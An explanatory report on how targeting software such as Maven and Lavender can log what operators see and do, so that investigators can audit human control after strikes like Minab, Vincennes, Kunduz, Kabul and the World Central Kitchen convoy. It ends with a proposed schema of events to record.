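# Logging operator actions in targeting systems so that human control can be audited after strikes

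## Why a recorded approval does not show that a person decided

Targeting is the process by which an armed force chooses what to attack, checks that the attack would be lawful, and assigns a weapon. Software now does part of that work. Some of it runs inside weapons that can select and fire on a target while a person supervises. The rest is decision-support software, which gathers data and proposes, ranks or describes targets for people to decide on. Militaries that use these tools tend to assure the public that a human makes the decision to use force. During the war with Iran that began in February 2026, Pete Hegseth, the US defence secretary, told senators that "humans make decisions" and that AI does not make lethal decisions, as Lyngaas reports in *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*.

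The plainest evidence that a person decided on a strike is a recorded approval: a name, a time and an accepted target. The entry shows that someone using a particular account accepted the target, but not whether that person had looked at the evidence or could have refused. At a hearing covered by Military Times, Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, told the US House of Representatives' Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control." To test whether a person decided, an investigator would need an operator log, a time-stamped record of what a targeting console or application showed a person and what the person did there.

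### One target, from nomination to weapon release

Soldiers call this sequence the kill chain. Its steps have traditionally involved intelligence analysts, imagery specialists, targeteers (staff who match targets to objectives and weapons), lawyers, operational commanders and launch crews, according to the Los Angeles Times's *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). The names and order of the steps vary between armed forces, but a warehouse that an army suspects of storing missiles would go through roughly the following stages.

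The warehouse enters the system as a nomination, a target that a person or program has proposed for approval. An analyst may nominate it after weeks of watching the road outside, or software may pick it out of satellite images and rank it above other candidates. The US military does much of this in the Maven Smart System, a Palantir product that combines more than 150 data inputs. Lyngaas describes a demonstration in which Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, used Maven to identify possible targets and move them into a workflow for military leaders. Staff had previously moved detections by hand across eight or nine systems. A person can stop a weak nomination at this point if staff sort through the machine's list instead of simply forwarding it.

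Analysts next have to identify the target by confirming that the building is the one in the file, that the file describes its use correctly, and that this use hasn't changed. Software assembles the file from images, intercepts and database entries, some of which may be years old. Analysts can ask for a new image or reject the classification, but they are unlikely to do either unless something on the screen gives them reason to doubt the file.

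The legal and collateral-damage reviews come next. International humanitarian law (IHL), the law that governs the conduct of armed conflict, requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify that a target is a military objective. It also forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the military advantage. Lawyers advise on both points. Other staff use software for the geometry and estimate the harm based on the weapon's effects, the buildings nearby and how many people are likely to be there at that hour. They can propose a smaller warhead, a strike at night, or no strike. If the database wrongly describes the warehouse as empty, their estimate will be too low however carefully they calculate.

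A commander with the necessary authority accepts, defers or refuses the target, often based on a summary. If the commander accepts, a crew releases the weapon. A drone crew watching a warehouse can still abort if a bus pulls up outside. A ship's crew firing a cruise missile at a set of coordinates cannot see the target, so the last person able to make an informed refusal is someone earlier in the chain.

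People at each stage rely on the stage before. "A person approved it" can describe a commander who examined the evidence or one who trusted a lawyer who trusted an analyst who trusted a database. Speed makes the second more likely. In past conflicts, staff took hours to prepare lists of proposed targets. People involved in the Pentagon's internal review told the Los Angeles Times that Maven condensed much of that work into several minutes before the attack on Iran.

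### In the loop, on the loop, and approval in name only

A person is in the loop when no attack can go ahead without that person's authorisation, and on the loop when the system can attack without it while the person watches and can stop it. Decision-support systems keep a person in the loop, at least formally, since somebody has to turn a recommendation into an attack. A ship's automatic gun, which has seconds to hit an incoming missile, may run with a person on the loop. A Pentagon official told Lyngaas that a human operator has always been in the loop under the department's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons.

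"In the loop" and "on the loop" describe where a person stands in the procedure, not what the person does there. With a person in the loop, every attack produces a log entry, whereas with a person on the loop, an entry appears only when the supervisor intervenes. If the log shows no entries for a night, the supervisor could have been alert and seen no reason to act, or could have left the room.

A nominal approval is one given without an examination that could have led to refusal. An operator who stares at a screen for ten minutes still approves nominally if the screen shows only the system's conclusion or if a refusal would have had no effect. The Lantos Commission opened its hearing with a case from Kirkuk in 2004. Nick Ellison, an Army squad leader, met two young men firing a machine gun from a car, saw panic in the face of one of them and ordered his soldiers to hold fire. The men were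 celebrating their brother's wedding. Unlike the operator at the screen, Ellison could see something that could change his mind and had the authority to act on it.

The result of a strike does not reveal which kind of approval preceded it. A nominal approval can land on a lawful target, and a conscientious reviewer can approve a disastrous strike because the file was wrong. An audit of human control therefore has to answer four questions about the approval itself:

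1. **What was on the person's screen?** The part of the log that preserves this is the display record. Without it, an investigator knows what the database contained but not what reached the reviewer.
2. **For how long?** Time on task is the time a person spent with a nomination and its evidence open. A nomination may wait six hours in a queue and get fifteen seconds of attention. How much a given duration proves is a harder matter, which depends on the case and on the reviewer's other work.
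3. **What did the person change or refuse?** A human action that rejects, changes or stops what the system proposed or was doing is an override. A reviewer who has never made one may have had excellent nominations, or may have been approving nominally.
4. **Who approved what?** The commander, the lawyer and the analyst each accept a different proposition, and a single entry reading "approved" merges them.

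### The school in Minab

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, missiles struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran. The Los Angeles Times reports two US Tomahawk cruise missiles, while *Do not forget Minab*, in the Iranian newspaper Tehran Times, reports at least three missiles. In July, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) still listed the number of munitions as unknown.

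The death tolls also differ. In March, OPB's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026) reported at least 165 civilians dead. Military Times, citing UN and Iranian officials, gives at least 168, more than 100 of them under the age of 12. Tehran Times also gives 168 and adds a later breakdown by the Minab prosecutor, who counted 156 dead, including 120 students (73 boys and 47 girls) and 26 teachers. The Los Angeles Times reports more than 150 dead, including at least 123 children, which is close to the prosecutor's count. Most of these figures come from Iranian officials. The US government had confirmed none of them when Fox News published *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school* in March, and The Philadelphia Inquirer found in July that no complete list of the dead existed. The prosecutor's count is at least itemised, and it is lower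 than Iran's earlier figure.

Outdated data reportedly caused the strike on the Iranian school. According to a New York Times report relayed by ARY News in *Pentagon initial report holds US military responsible for Iran school attack* (2026), staff at US Central Command (CENTCOM), which runs American operations in the Middle East, built the target coordinates from old material supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency. The school building had once been inside an Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps compound. Amnesty International's analysis of satellite images, cited by Military Times, indicates that the wall separating the two was built sometime between 2013 and 2016. By 2018, images showed brightly painted walls, a soccer pitch and play markings on the ground, according to the Los Angeles Times.

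At least one intelligence analyst noticed changes to the site as early as 2019 and entered comments about them in a system that was not connected to the main military intelligence database. The site kept its old classification and was entered into Maven with other potential targets, and Maven included it among the recommended targets for the first day. Officials told the Los Angeles Times that some CENTCOM personnel had expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding deficiencies in it, and that no evidence shows its software was at fault. No one from the Pentagon's civilian-harm teams reviewed the site. Such reviews had become routine but were not mandatory, and CENTCOM's team had shrunk from ten people to one.

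This account comes from unnamed officials describing an unreleased report, so it may be incomplete or slanted towards the views of those who chose to talk. If it is broadly right, a series of people handled the school as a target, and each could believe that someone else, or the software, had checked the age of the data. Their approvals would look normal on file. Only a display record could show whether any of them had the 2018 image on screen, or the 2019 remarks, or just a label reading "Revolutionary Guard facility".

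That gap is more serious because a second account describes the target differently. In September a UN fact-finding mission concluded that there were reasonable grounds to believe US forces had carried out the strike and that it was a war crime. According to The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*, the mission found that the United States had relied on intelligence suggesting that a senior Iranian commander was at the site, and had failed to verify it adequately. The officials in the Los Angeles Times account describe a misclassified building and mention no commander. Both accounts could be true, but confirming that a building is a naval facility requires different evidence from confirming that a commander is inside it, and nobody outside the investigation can currently tell which task the reviewers thought they had. Gary Corn, a former legal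 adviser to the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, told Lyngaas that an investigation would ask whether it was reasonable to rely on the intelligence and on the output of any AI system involved. That is hard to judge without knowing what the output looked like to the person relying on it.

On 12 March more than 120 House Democrats wrote to the Pentagon asking whether the military had used artificial intelligence, including the Maven Smart System, to identify the school as a target. A yes or no answer would be of limited use to them. The harder question is whether a person checked the site before the strike, against what evidence, and with what power to remove it from the target list.

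The official response since then has mostly been delay. In March, Hegseth announced a command investigation led by a general officer from outside CENTCOM and promised to share the truth "when we have it". On 19 May, CENTCOM's commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, said the work was "coming to an end" (Bloomberg Government, *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says*, 2026). If the lawmakers whom KEYT cited are right, the investigating officer had already submitted a first version in April and CENTCOM was holding it. In June, senators tried to pressure Hegseth with a draft defence bill that would restrict three-quarters of his travel budget until he turned over details of the strike (Bloomberg Government, *Senators Seek to Pressure Hegseth on Iran Girls' School Strike*, 2026). Lawmakers again demanded the findings on 13 July (Stewart and Ali, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release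 findings from probe of Iran school strike*, 2026).

In October the Pentagon was planning to withhold the report until after the midterm elections, according to Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026). In late November, after the elections, the Arabic-language Wattan News Agency's *أسرار حرب إيران.. ماذا يخفي البنتاغون عن العالم؟* summarised an article in The Atlantic reporting that CENTCOM still had not published its report and Hegseth had not explained the strike. So as December began, the Pentagon had published no findings on Maven's part in the strike or on who had verified the target.

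### Twenty seconds in Gaza

The best-known allegation of nominal approval concerns the Israeli army. In April 2024 the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham published *'Lavender'* in +972 Magazine and Local Call, drawing on accounts from six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war in Gaza. They described Lavender as a system that rated residents of Gaza by how likely they were to belong to the armed wings of Hamas or Islamic Jihad. They said officers often spent about 20 seconds reviewing each proposed target before authorising a strike, mainly to check that the target was a man. One of the six described his own contribution as a stamp of approval.

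The Israeli military denied that it uses an AI system to identify terrorist operatives or to predict whether someone is one. It said that its information systems are merely tools for analysts, and that its directives require analysts to examine each target independently.

Timing data would not resolve the part of this dispute that concerns what Lavender is. On the review itself, the military described what its rules require, while the officers described what they did on shift. Both accounts could be true if officers habitually skipped the independent examination that the rules required. The twenty seconds might also have been a final check after colleagues had spent longer on the same person, although the officers' account suggests otherwise. A log containing the time spent on each proposal and the display record would greatly help in deciding between these explanations. Neither Israel for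 Lavender nor the United States for Minab has published such a log.

### A thousand targets in a day

Without logs, critics often argue from the pace of strikes that nobody can examine targets that fast. US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran war, according to the Los Angeles Times. Michael Kurilla, the retired general who preceded Cooper at CENTCOM, has said that the system he helped build there could handle over a thousand every 24 hours.

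A day's strike count does not show how much time reviewers had for each target, because it does not include the number of cells (teams that review nominations together). If one cell reviews 1,000 targets in turn over 24 hours without a break, it has about 86 seconds for each, which is very little for a decision about a building with people in it. If 20 cells split the same 1,000 targets and work in parallel, each cell reviews 50 and has almost 29 minutes per target.

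The calculation also assumes that staff reviewed the targets on the day of the strikes. Much of the review of planned targets happens earlier, and American files had listed the Minab site as a military compound for years. The fast pace on 28 February could therefore have followed months of careful preparation, or staff could have assembled the target list in minutes the week before.

Even if the number of cells were known, it would give only the average review time per nomination. Twenty cells working around the clock have 480 hours a day between them. They could spend 20 seconds on each of 900 nominations, or five hours in total, and have more than four and a half hours for each of the remaining 100. The average would still be almost 29 minutes, although nine in ten nominations had received only 20 seconds of review.

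## How investigators reconstruct human decisions today

Investigators cannot tell from averages what one reviewer did with one nomination. When a strike goes wrong, they have to work that out from whatever the equipment recorded, messages that staff sent each other for other purposes, and what the people involved remember. A post-strike investigation is any official inquiry of this kind, from a quick assessment of a civilian-harm claim to a command or criminal investigation. Armed forces have different names and rules for these inquiries, but the serious ones tend to follow the same steps in the same order.

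### From the first report of harm to the findings

An investigation begins when a unit notices its own mistake or when news of it comes from outside. After Israeli drones killed seven people working for the charity World Central Kitchen in Gaza on 1 April 2024, the Israel Defense Forces (IDF) maintained that they had recognised the error almost immediately. But IDF personnel indicated to Air Chief Marshal Mark Binskin, whom Australia appointed to review Israel's response, that the military had found out through social media about an hour later, according to the Australian Government's *Special Adviser Public Report on the Government of Israel's Response* (2024).

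Staff then make a first assessment of whether their forces struck at that place and time, and whether the strike probably caused the harm. US Africa Command (AFRICOM) confirmed that it struck near Jamaame, in southern Somalia, on 14 and 15 November 2025, but did not accept that the strikes killed the 10 to 12 civilians whom local people reported dead. UA.News' *AFRICOM did not link Jamaame civilian deaths to US strikes* reports that the command applied a preponderance-of-evidence standard, under which it accepts responsibility only if its strike more likely than not caused the harm. AFRICOM did not say whether it had interviewed any witnesses. It can reopen the assessment if new information arrives, but until then no investigator questions the operators.

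If the claim is not dismissed, a commander appoints someone from outside the unit to investigate. On 3 July 1988, the day the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, General George Crist of CENTCOM chose Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who was from outside the ship but worked for Crist as director of policy and plans. Israel assigns these investigations to a Fact-Finding and Assessment Mechanism outside the chain of command, and a retired major general led its World Central Kitchen (WCK) inquiry.

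The investigator's team collects the records before they disappear or change. After the Vincennes shootdown, the Navy hand-delivered the ship's data tapes to a weapons laboratory in Dahlgren, Virginia, under chain of custody, the documented history of who held a record and what they did with it. Fogarty also sought the airliner's flight recorder and wreckage from Iran through diplomatic channels but had neither when he reported, according to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988).

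Investigators interview the people involved while this work is under way. Fogarty's team began questioning crews aboard the ships on 6 July and held formal hearings in Bahrain from 13 to 19 July. In Israel, all military personnel must cooperate with the fact-finding team, which aims to learn quickly what failed, but military police cannot use its report as evidence. If prosecutors want a criminal case, the police have to collect all the evidence again, and by then a drone operator may be recalling events from months earlier.

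Investigators next build a timeline. Fogarty's staff fitted witness statements into a sequence of events that technicians had extracted from the tapes. Recorded times matter most at this step because few people can remember a seven-minute emergency to the second.

Finally, the investigator submits findings of fact, opinions and recommendations, which superiors can change. Crist approved Fogarty's findings of fact on 5 August but rejected several of his recommendations. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, added his own comments on 18 August. According to another copy of the U.S. Department of Defense report, Defence Secretary Frank Carlucci approved the result a day later, 47 days after the shootdown, and ordered the withdrawal of an administrative censure that Crist had reported. The Israeli fact-finders spent less than 72 hours on the WCK strikes and did not speak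 to WCK or its security contractor in that time. CENTCOM had published nothing on Minab after nine months.

### The records a strike leaves behind

Investigators may find seven kinds of record, though few strikes leave all of them. Aircraft and drones produce sensor video. Radios and intercoms produce audio if someone set them to record. Command centres coordinate by typed chat, which leaves a log with times and account names. Duty staff keep a strike log, a running list of targets, weapons, times and approving authorities. The target folder holds the images, intelligence and reviews behind a nomination, and the collateral-damage estimate sets out the expected harm to civilians. Console data is whatever a workstation or weapon system stored about the selections and commands people entered.

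The table sets these records against the four audit questions.

| Record | What was on the person's screen? | For how long? | What did the person change or refuse? | Who approved what? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor video | What the camera captured, not which feeds a person had open | No | Whether the crew fired or held off | No |
| Radio and intercom audio | Only what people described aloud | No | Spoken objections and abort calls | Approvals given by voice |
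| Chat logs | Images or coordinates that people posted | No, only when they typed | Written objections | Approvals given in chat |
| Strike log | No | No | Refusals, if staff enter them | Usually a name, a time and a target |
| Target folder | What a reviewer could have opened | No | Edits, if the system keeps old versions | Signatures at each review |
| Collateral-damage estimate | The estimate itself, if the reviewer opened it | No | Changes of weapon or timing between versions | Whose authority the strike needed |
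| Console data | Often enough to rebuild part of the display | How long an item stayed selected | Commands entered | The station or account, not always the person |

Only console data helps investigators much in estimating how long someone spent on a task. The timestamp on a chat message shows when it was sent, say 22:46, but an analyst who typed nothing for the next ten minutes may have been studying the video or talking to a colleague.

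The number of records a strike leaves also depends on how urgent it was. Lawfare's *The Biden Administration Faces a Reckoning Decades in the Making* (2022) describes three kinds of American strike. For a deliberate strike, the targeting manual assumes up to ten days of preparation and typically requires at least 24 hours. A dynamic strike, against a target that turns up unexpectedly, follows a shortened version of the same process. The manual does not cover self-defence strikes, which rest on a unit's right to respond to a hostile act or demonstrated hostile intent. A deliberate strike should therefore leave a full target folder and a collateral-damage estimate; the higher the estimate, the more senior the commander who must approve the strike. A self-defence strike may leave only video, radio traffic and an entry in the strike log. According to Lawfare, American forces invoked self-defence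 during the war against the Islamic State even when the threat was not so clear, so investigators probably have few records for some of the strikes that most need explaining.

### Vincennes and the altitude of Iran Air 655

The Vincennes case has the richest public record of what people did at their consoles, although it is nearly four decades old. The ship's Aegis combat system linked a powerful radar to computers and displays. According to Iran Chamber Society's *Shooting Down Iran Air Flight 655*, three of these computers, which handled the radar, the tactical picture and the weapons, saved the signals they processed to magnetic tape. Specialists used the tapes to reconstruct the operators' actions and compared the results with the operators' statements.

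The Airbus took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that Iran's air force shared with civilian traffic, while the Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats. The ship's crew tagged the airliner as an F-14 fighter. The decision to fire came seven minutes and five seconds after the ship first detected the aircraft, and Captain Will Rogers had known of a possible air threat for about four minutes by then.

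Rogers received correct altitude reports until the aircraft was about 15 nautical miles away, at 06:53:45 Greenwich time. The tactical information coordinator then began to report over an internal voice circuit that the aircraft was descending. Rogers gave the order to fire at 06:54:05. The investigation put the interval between the first wrong report and the decision at 20 to 30 seconds. The tapes show that the aircraft climbed steadily throughout, and according to Crowe's endorsement it was above 13,000 feet at the time of firing.

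Three other crew members supported the coordinator's belief that the plane was descending, though it was unclear whether they had reached that view independently. Their version also reached the public first. Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* reports that Crowe initially described a plane diving at between 7,000 and 9,000 feet, at more than 500 miles an hour and outside its normal air corridor, whereas Fogarty found that it was climbing at no more than 475 miles an hour inside the corridor. The ship's situation report after the engagement also contradicted its tapes. Without the tapes, investigators would have had to weigh the matching accounts of several sailors against radar data from another ship, USS Sides, which had also tracked a climb.

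Two explanations for the mistake differ on what the coordinator had in front of him. Crist reasoned that he could not have been reading from his character read-out, a small text display at his console, because it would have shown the altitude rising. A Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist, who arrived after the hearings had closed, suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which a person under stress who is already sure that an attack is under way may reject data that do not fit.

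Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War* attributes the error to a track number, the label Aegis uses to identify each aircraft. Rogers asked about track 4474, and his crew correctly answered that it was descending. By then the computer had given Flight 655 the number 4131 and reassigned 4474 to a US Navy jet, so on this account somebody read the altitude of the wrong aircraft.

The track number explains one reply well, but it less obviously explains the coordinator's testimony that he reported a descent at 11 miles, possibly at ten, and again at nine. To choose between the explanations, an investigator would need to know which track each console had selected during those 20 seconds. Crowe wrote that the investigation had not managed to reconcile the crew's belief with the data.

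Even good console data cannot show whether an operator misread a figure or never looked at it. Crist criticised the air-warfare officer sitting beside Rogers for passing on the false report without checking it, since the read-out on the console in front of him would have shown the climb. The tapes could establish that the figure was available at that position, but not whether he had looked at it. The officer addressed this in his testimony, saying he had no reason to doubt the people reporting to him.

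Rogers had even less chance of seeing the altitude for himself. The command team relied on four 42-inch-square screens that could not show altitude in real time. Crist wrote that the captain's display and his "hook", the track selected at his console, had stayed on the gunboats, which supports the view that Rogers decided about the aircraft from what he heard. The U.S. Department of Defense endorsements give no closer description of what any one decision-maker was examining.

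The reviewers still disagreed about how much the false report had mattered. Crist thought it might have been pivotal. Crowe doubted that one piece of information would have been decisive, given the other signs of threat and the little time left.

### Coordinates and footage in Kunduz and Kabul

On 3 October 2015 an American AC-130 gunship fired on a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, in northern Afghanistan, and killed 42 people. The crew had been looking for a nearby Taliban-held building. That November General John Campbell, then the US commander in Afghanistan, gave reporters the investigation's main findings. About a minute before firing, the crew had sent the coordinates of their target to their headquarters at Bagram. Staff there had access to a no-strike list that included the hospital, but they did not realise that the coordinates matched its position. An equipment failure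 had also cut the video link from the aircraft, so they could not see what the crew saw.

The transmission and the list show that headquarters had both pieces of information before the first shot, but not whether anyone opened the list in that minute. Someone who checked and misread a long coordinate made a different mistake from someone who assumed the crew had already checked, and investigators would have to rely on the staff's own accounts to tell which happened. According to the Australian Government report, which cites Kunduz as a comparison, the military imposed suspensions, removals from command, reprimands and counselling, but did not consider the conduct to meet the requirements for a charge of unlawful killing.

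Video was the main record in the investigation of the Kabul strike. On 29 August 2021, three days after a suicide bombing at the city's airport, US drone operators fired a missile at a car they believed was carrying explosives for another attack. The missile killed ten civilians, seven of them children. Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force inspector general, reviewed the footage and interviewed the people involved. He told reporters in November 2021 that a child was visible about two minutes before the launch, but only to a viewer who was looking for one. He blamed errors in execution, confirmation bias and breakdowns in communication, and found no violation of the law. His full report stayed classified.

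Said's remark about the child describes what the footage shows. He watched it knowing how the strike had ended, and he could pause and replay it. To learn what the strike team had a fair chance of noticing, an investigator would also need to know who had that feed open, how large it was on the screen and what else they were watching. The team's testimony can supply some of this, but team members who have since learned that children were there may find it hard to recall honestly what they saw before they knew.

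### The order not to strike the aid convoy

The World Central Kitchen (WCK) inquiry had the drone video and an operations order for the aid delivery, with a separate annex on the convoy's movements. It also had a detailed request from WCK that listed the vehicles and route and included photographs of the staff.

According to the IDF's timeline, as reproduced by Newsio (2024), a drone operator spotted an armed person on an aid lorry at 22:28. At 22:46 a second gunman joined the first, and the brigade's staff took them for Hamas fighters. The brigade asked to attack the escort vehicles outside the warehouse, and its superiors refused because humanitarian trucks were too close. WCK's three cars then drove off. Between 23:09 and 23:13 the drones hit them, about two minutes apart.

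The head of the Israeli inquiry told Binskin that the division commander had directed that no more strikes occur around humanitarian convoys that night. This override was correct and came about twenty minutes before the first strike. The brigade commander passed the direction on to his chief of staff, but brigade staff later judged that the situation had changed once the cars left the warehouse. The inquiry called this an incorrect interpretation of the direction.

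Whether that was a misreading or disobedience depends heavily on the wording of the commander's direction. An order not to hit these cars while they stood beside the trucks might have lapsed when they drove away, but an order covering the whole night would still have applied. According to the Australian Government report, the inquiry did not state how the commander gave the direction or whether it counted as a formal order. Any attack in that zone needed the division commander's approval, and the published account describes no such approval for the strike at 23:09.

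Voice recordings might have settled this, but the 90 minutes of unedited drone footage that Binskin watched had no sound. Declassified Australia's *Evidence Withheld in Israeli Killings of Aid Workers* (2024) says that Israel holds detailed audio and kept it from him. Binskin wrote that Israel had supported all his requests, but he did not say whether he had asked for the audio. He had no investigative powers, so he could not have compelled anyone to produce it.

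The documents also leave open why the brigade and the drone operator did not know the details of the convoy plan. Binskin attributed this to a failure to "fully disseminate and/or read" the annex. If nobody sent the annex to the brigade, the failure lay above the brigade. If it arrived and nobody opened it, the officers who dismissed the convoy as a Hamas operation had the details available to them. A log of who received the file and who opened it would show which happened.

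The video clips shown to outsiders made some details harder to see than they had been on the night, and at least one easier. Foreign officials saw an edited clip of about five minutes, which was so grainy that they wondered how anyone could have decided to strike based on it. Binskin later confirmed from the unedited footage that the operators had been watching a sharper image. Journalists also saw a "somewhat blurry" video, according to BBC's *Israel-Gaza*, but the gunfire was clear because the footage had been slowed down.

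A drone operator had reported that a person was putting a gun into a WCK car, but a review of the unedited video the next morning showed that this was wrong. The IDF also concluded that the attack cell had broken its rules by striking the second and third cars without a new identification. The video could show how little time passed between the missiles, but evidence that no identification had been carried out had to come from other records or from the officers.

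The IDF dismissed the brigade's fire support commander and its chief of staff from their posts and formally reprimanded three more senior officers. An Israeli military prosecutor later declined to bring criminal proceedings. *'Guilt by association'*, a Guardian investigation carried by the Irish Examiner, rejects the official emphasis on a few officers' errors and attributes the deaths to a wider practice of marking people as targets because of whom they were with. An inquiry into one night cannot settle that dispute, which would require records of how the same staff classified people in many other strikes, including those nobody complained about.

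### What outsiders can infer about Maven in Somalia

Investigators outside the military work backwards from a strike's effects. They can date a crater, interview survivors and match a fragment to a weapon, but physical evidence seldom identifies the person responsible. After a strike killed a pregnant woman and three of her children near Baxaya, in northern Somalia, in May 2026, weapons analysts identified the munition as Turkish-made and the probable aircraft as a Bayraktar TB2 drone. Three governments fly that drone over Somalia, and The Rio Times' *Probe Ties Turkish Missile to Somalia Strike* (2026) reports that none would say which of them had fired.

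*Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), published by the monitoring group Airwars, examines targeting software from outside by studying a whole campaign. It compares American strikes in Somalia in the two years on either side of December 2017, when, according to the journalist Katrina Manson, Maven's image-recognition algorithms arrived at an airbase that US special forces used there. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) reports that strikes attributed to US forces rose from 64 to 153, and the minimum number of civilians killed rose from 25 to 79. Civilians were reported killed or injured in roughly one strike in seven before Maven and in more than one in five afterwards.

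Most of the additional deaths resulted from the increase in strikes. The earlier period had about 0.39 civilian deaths per strike and the later one about 0.52. At the earlier rate, the later period's 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, so the increase in strikes accounts for about 35 of the 54 additional deaths and the higher rate for about 19.

The higher rate is also less certain than the totals. If the reported shares correspond to about 9 harmful strikes out of 64 and 31 out of 153, a difference this large would appear about a quarter of the time even if the risk per strike had not changed.

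The rules of the campaign also changed in March 2017, when President Trump designated parts of Somalia as areas of active hostilities. According to The Nation's *Inside the Secretive US Air Campaign In Somalia*, AFRICOM could then kill anyone it judged to be a member of the armed group al-Shabaab, and needed less coordination with other agencies beforehand. Lower-ranking commanders also gained the power to approve strikes. These changes could have increased both the number of strikes and the harm from each, even if software had no effect. They also complicate the comparison, because about nine months of the "before" period fell under the looser rules.

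The underlying data also have weaknesses. Airwars draws on news reports, military statements, social media and documents obtained through freedom-of-information requests. *Back Again How Airborne Strikes Against al Shabaab Further U.S. Imperialism* (2023), which analyzes the same database, found 329 likely US strikes, of which AFRICOM had claimed 245. Other sources attributed the remaining quarter to the United States. Hiiraan Online objects that some entries name the United States on the basis of a vague reference to "international partners." Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* notes that the Bureau of Investigative Journalism gathered much of the information from before 2019, so the organization collecting the reports changed during the "after" period. These weaknesses would matter little if errors were equally common in both periods, but nobody can be sure that they were.

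The data support Shabibi's claim that there is no evidence that the software reduced harm. Shabibi does not claim that it caused harm. A stronger conclusion is difficult to reach because the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI. With a list of those strikes, researchers could compare attacks with and without Maven in the same months and under the same rules, but they still could not tell whether operators had examined Maven's proposals.

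In October 2019, during the American raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Barisha, Syria, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. Two farm workers died and a third, Barakat, lost an arm. The military rejected his claim that he was a civilian victim. It opened a second review after an investigation by the broadcaster NPR but never released the results. Maven's part in the attack became public only in 2026, when Manson revealed it in a book, so for more than six years anyone studying the attack from public sources would have classed it as a strike without AI.

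Internal investigations sometimes become public. In 2023, five years after a drone strike in Somalia, The Intercept published the Pentagon's inquiry into it, which acknowledged that the strike had killed a woman and a child (Pulitzer Center, 2023). The inquiry covered only one strike in the period that Airwars studied.

### What the public accounts contain about screens

The four official investigations relied mostly on sensor data and communications. Fogarty had radar tapes, Campbell had the gunship's transmission, and Said and the Israeli fact-finders had drone video. Each could place events in order and identify at least one false belief, such as that the airliner was descending or that the aid worker was holding a gun.

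Public evidence about what an individual had on screen is much thinner, except in the Vincennes case. Investigators there could reconstruct console actions because Aegis recorded them, and they knew which displays could show altitude. Binskin established the quality of the Israeli operators' picture, but his account does not describe which other windows or documents the brigade staff had open. Campbell's and Said's public briefings described the information available to the teams, but not who had examined it. Classified files may contain more, and four notorious cases are not a representative sample of all investigations.

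Radar read-outs and video feeds are comparatively easy to reconstruct because investigators can replay the source. Decision-support software is harder because it assembles its display from many databases, and the ranking or label that a reviewer saw may change as soon as somebody updates a file. If the software keeps no record of what it displayed, an investigator who opens the same target nomination a month later may see something different from what the reviewer saw.

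## Deciding what to record

Decision-support software can easily record what an operator sees and does at a console, because all of it passes through the software. The software requires a signed-in account before it opens a file, and it has to register each click in order to respond. It discards most of this information within moments unless its designers decide otherwise. They have to choose which events to log, what to store with each one, and how to preserve what was on the screen.

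### Events in the life of a nomination

Ten kinds of event cover most of the path from nomination to weapon release. The table lists the details to store with each event and the audit question those details help answer.

| Event | What to store with it | Audit question |
|---|---|---|
| Nomination created | Person or program that proposed it, location, claimed use of the target, rank, sources | What did the person change or refuse? (This is the starting version.) |
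| Evidence opened and closed | Document and version, both times, whether the window was in front | What was on the screen? For how long? |
| Warning shown | Exact wording, position on the screen, when it appeared, when and how the person dismissed it | What was on the screen? For how long? |
| Query made | Exact words or filters, and the results, including an empty result | What was on the screen? |
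| Field edited | Old value, new value, author of the change | What did the person change or refuse? |
| Recommendation rejected | Version rejected, reason, what happened to the nomination next | What did the person change or refuse? |
| Legal advice given | Lawyer, question asked, file version reviewed, advice and conditions | Who approved what? |
| Approval | Source of the approver's authority, exact proposition accepted, file version, conditions, expiry | Who approved what? |
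| Release | Approval relied on, weapon, aim point, command sent, command received | Who approved what? |
| Abort | Who ordered it, when the order left the console, when the weapon received it, the result | What did the person change or refuse? |

The log should record when each window comes to the front or disappears behind another, as well as when each document is opened and closed. If an analyst opens the collateral-damage estimate and then drags a map over it, the opening and closing times alone will overstate how long the estimate was visible.

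Operators often filter out alerts that appear too frequently, so the software should record every warning it generates and whether the operator's settings displayed or hid it. In the Minab case, such a record would show whether Maven generated a warning about the old data and, if so, whether it appeared on anyone's screen.

Staff may nominate a rejected target again. This is legitimate if they have corrected the file, but they may instead resubmit it unchanged until a less careful reviewer accepts it. The new nomination has to include the number of the old one, or an investigator will see only the acceptance.

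Lawyers and commanders approve a particular version of a file, so the log should record which version. Suppose a lawyer clears version 3 of the warehouse file at 09:00, when it specifies a night attack, and at 09:40 a planner changes the time to midday. If the log records only "legal review complete", the commander will appear to have had legal advice on the midday attack. An expiry field also matters for orders to hold fire. A stated duration would have made it harder for the Israeli brigade staff to treat the direction about aid convoys as having lapsed.

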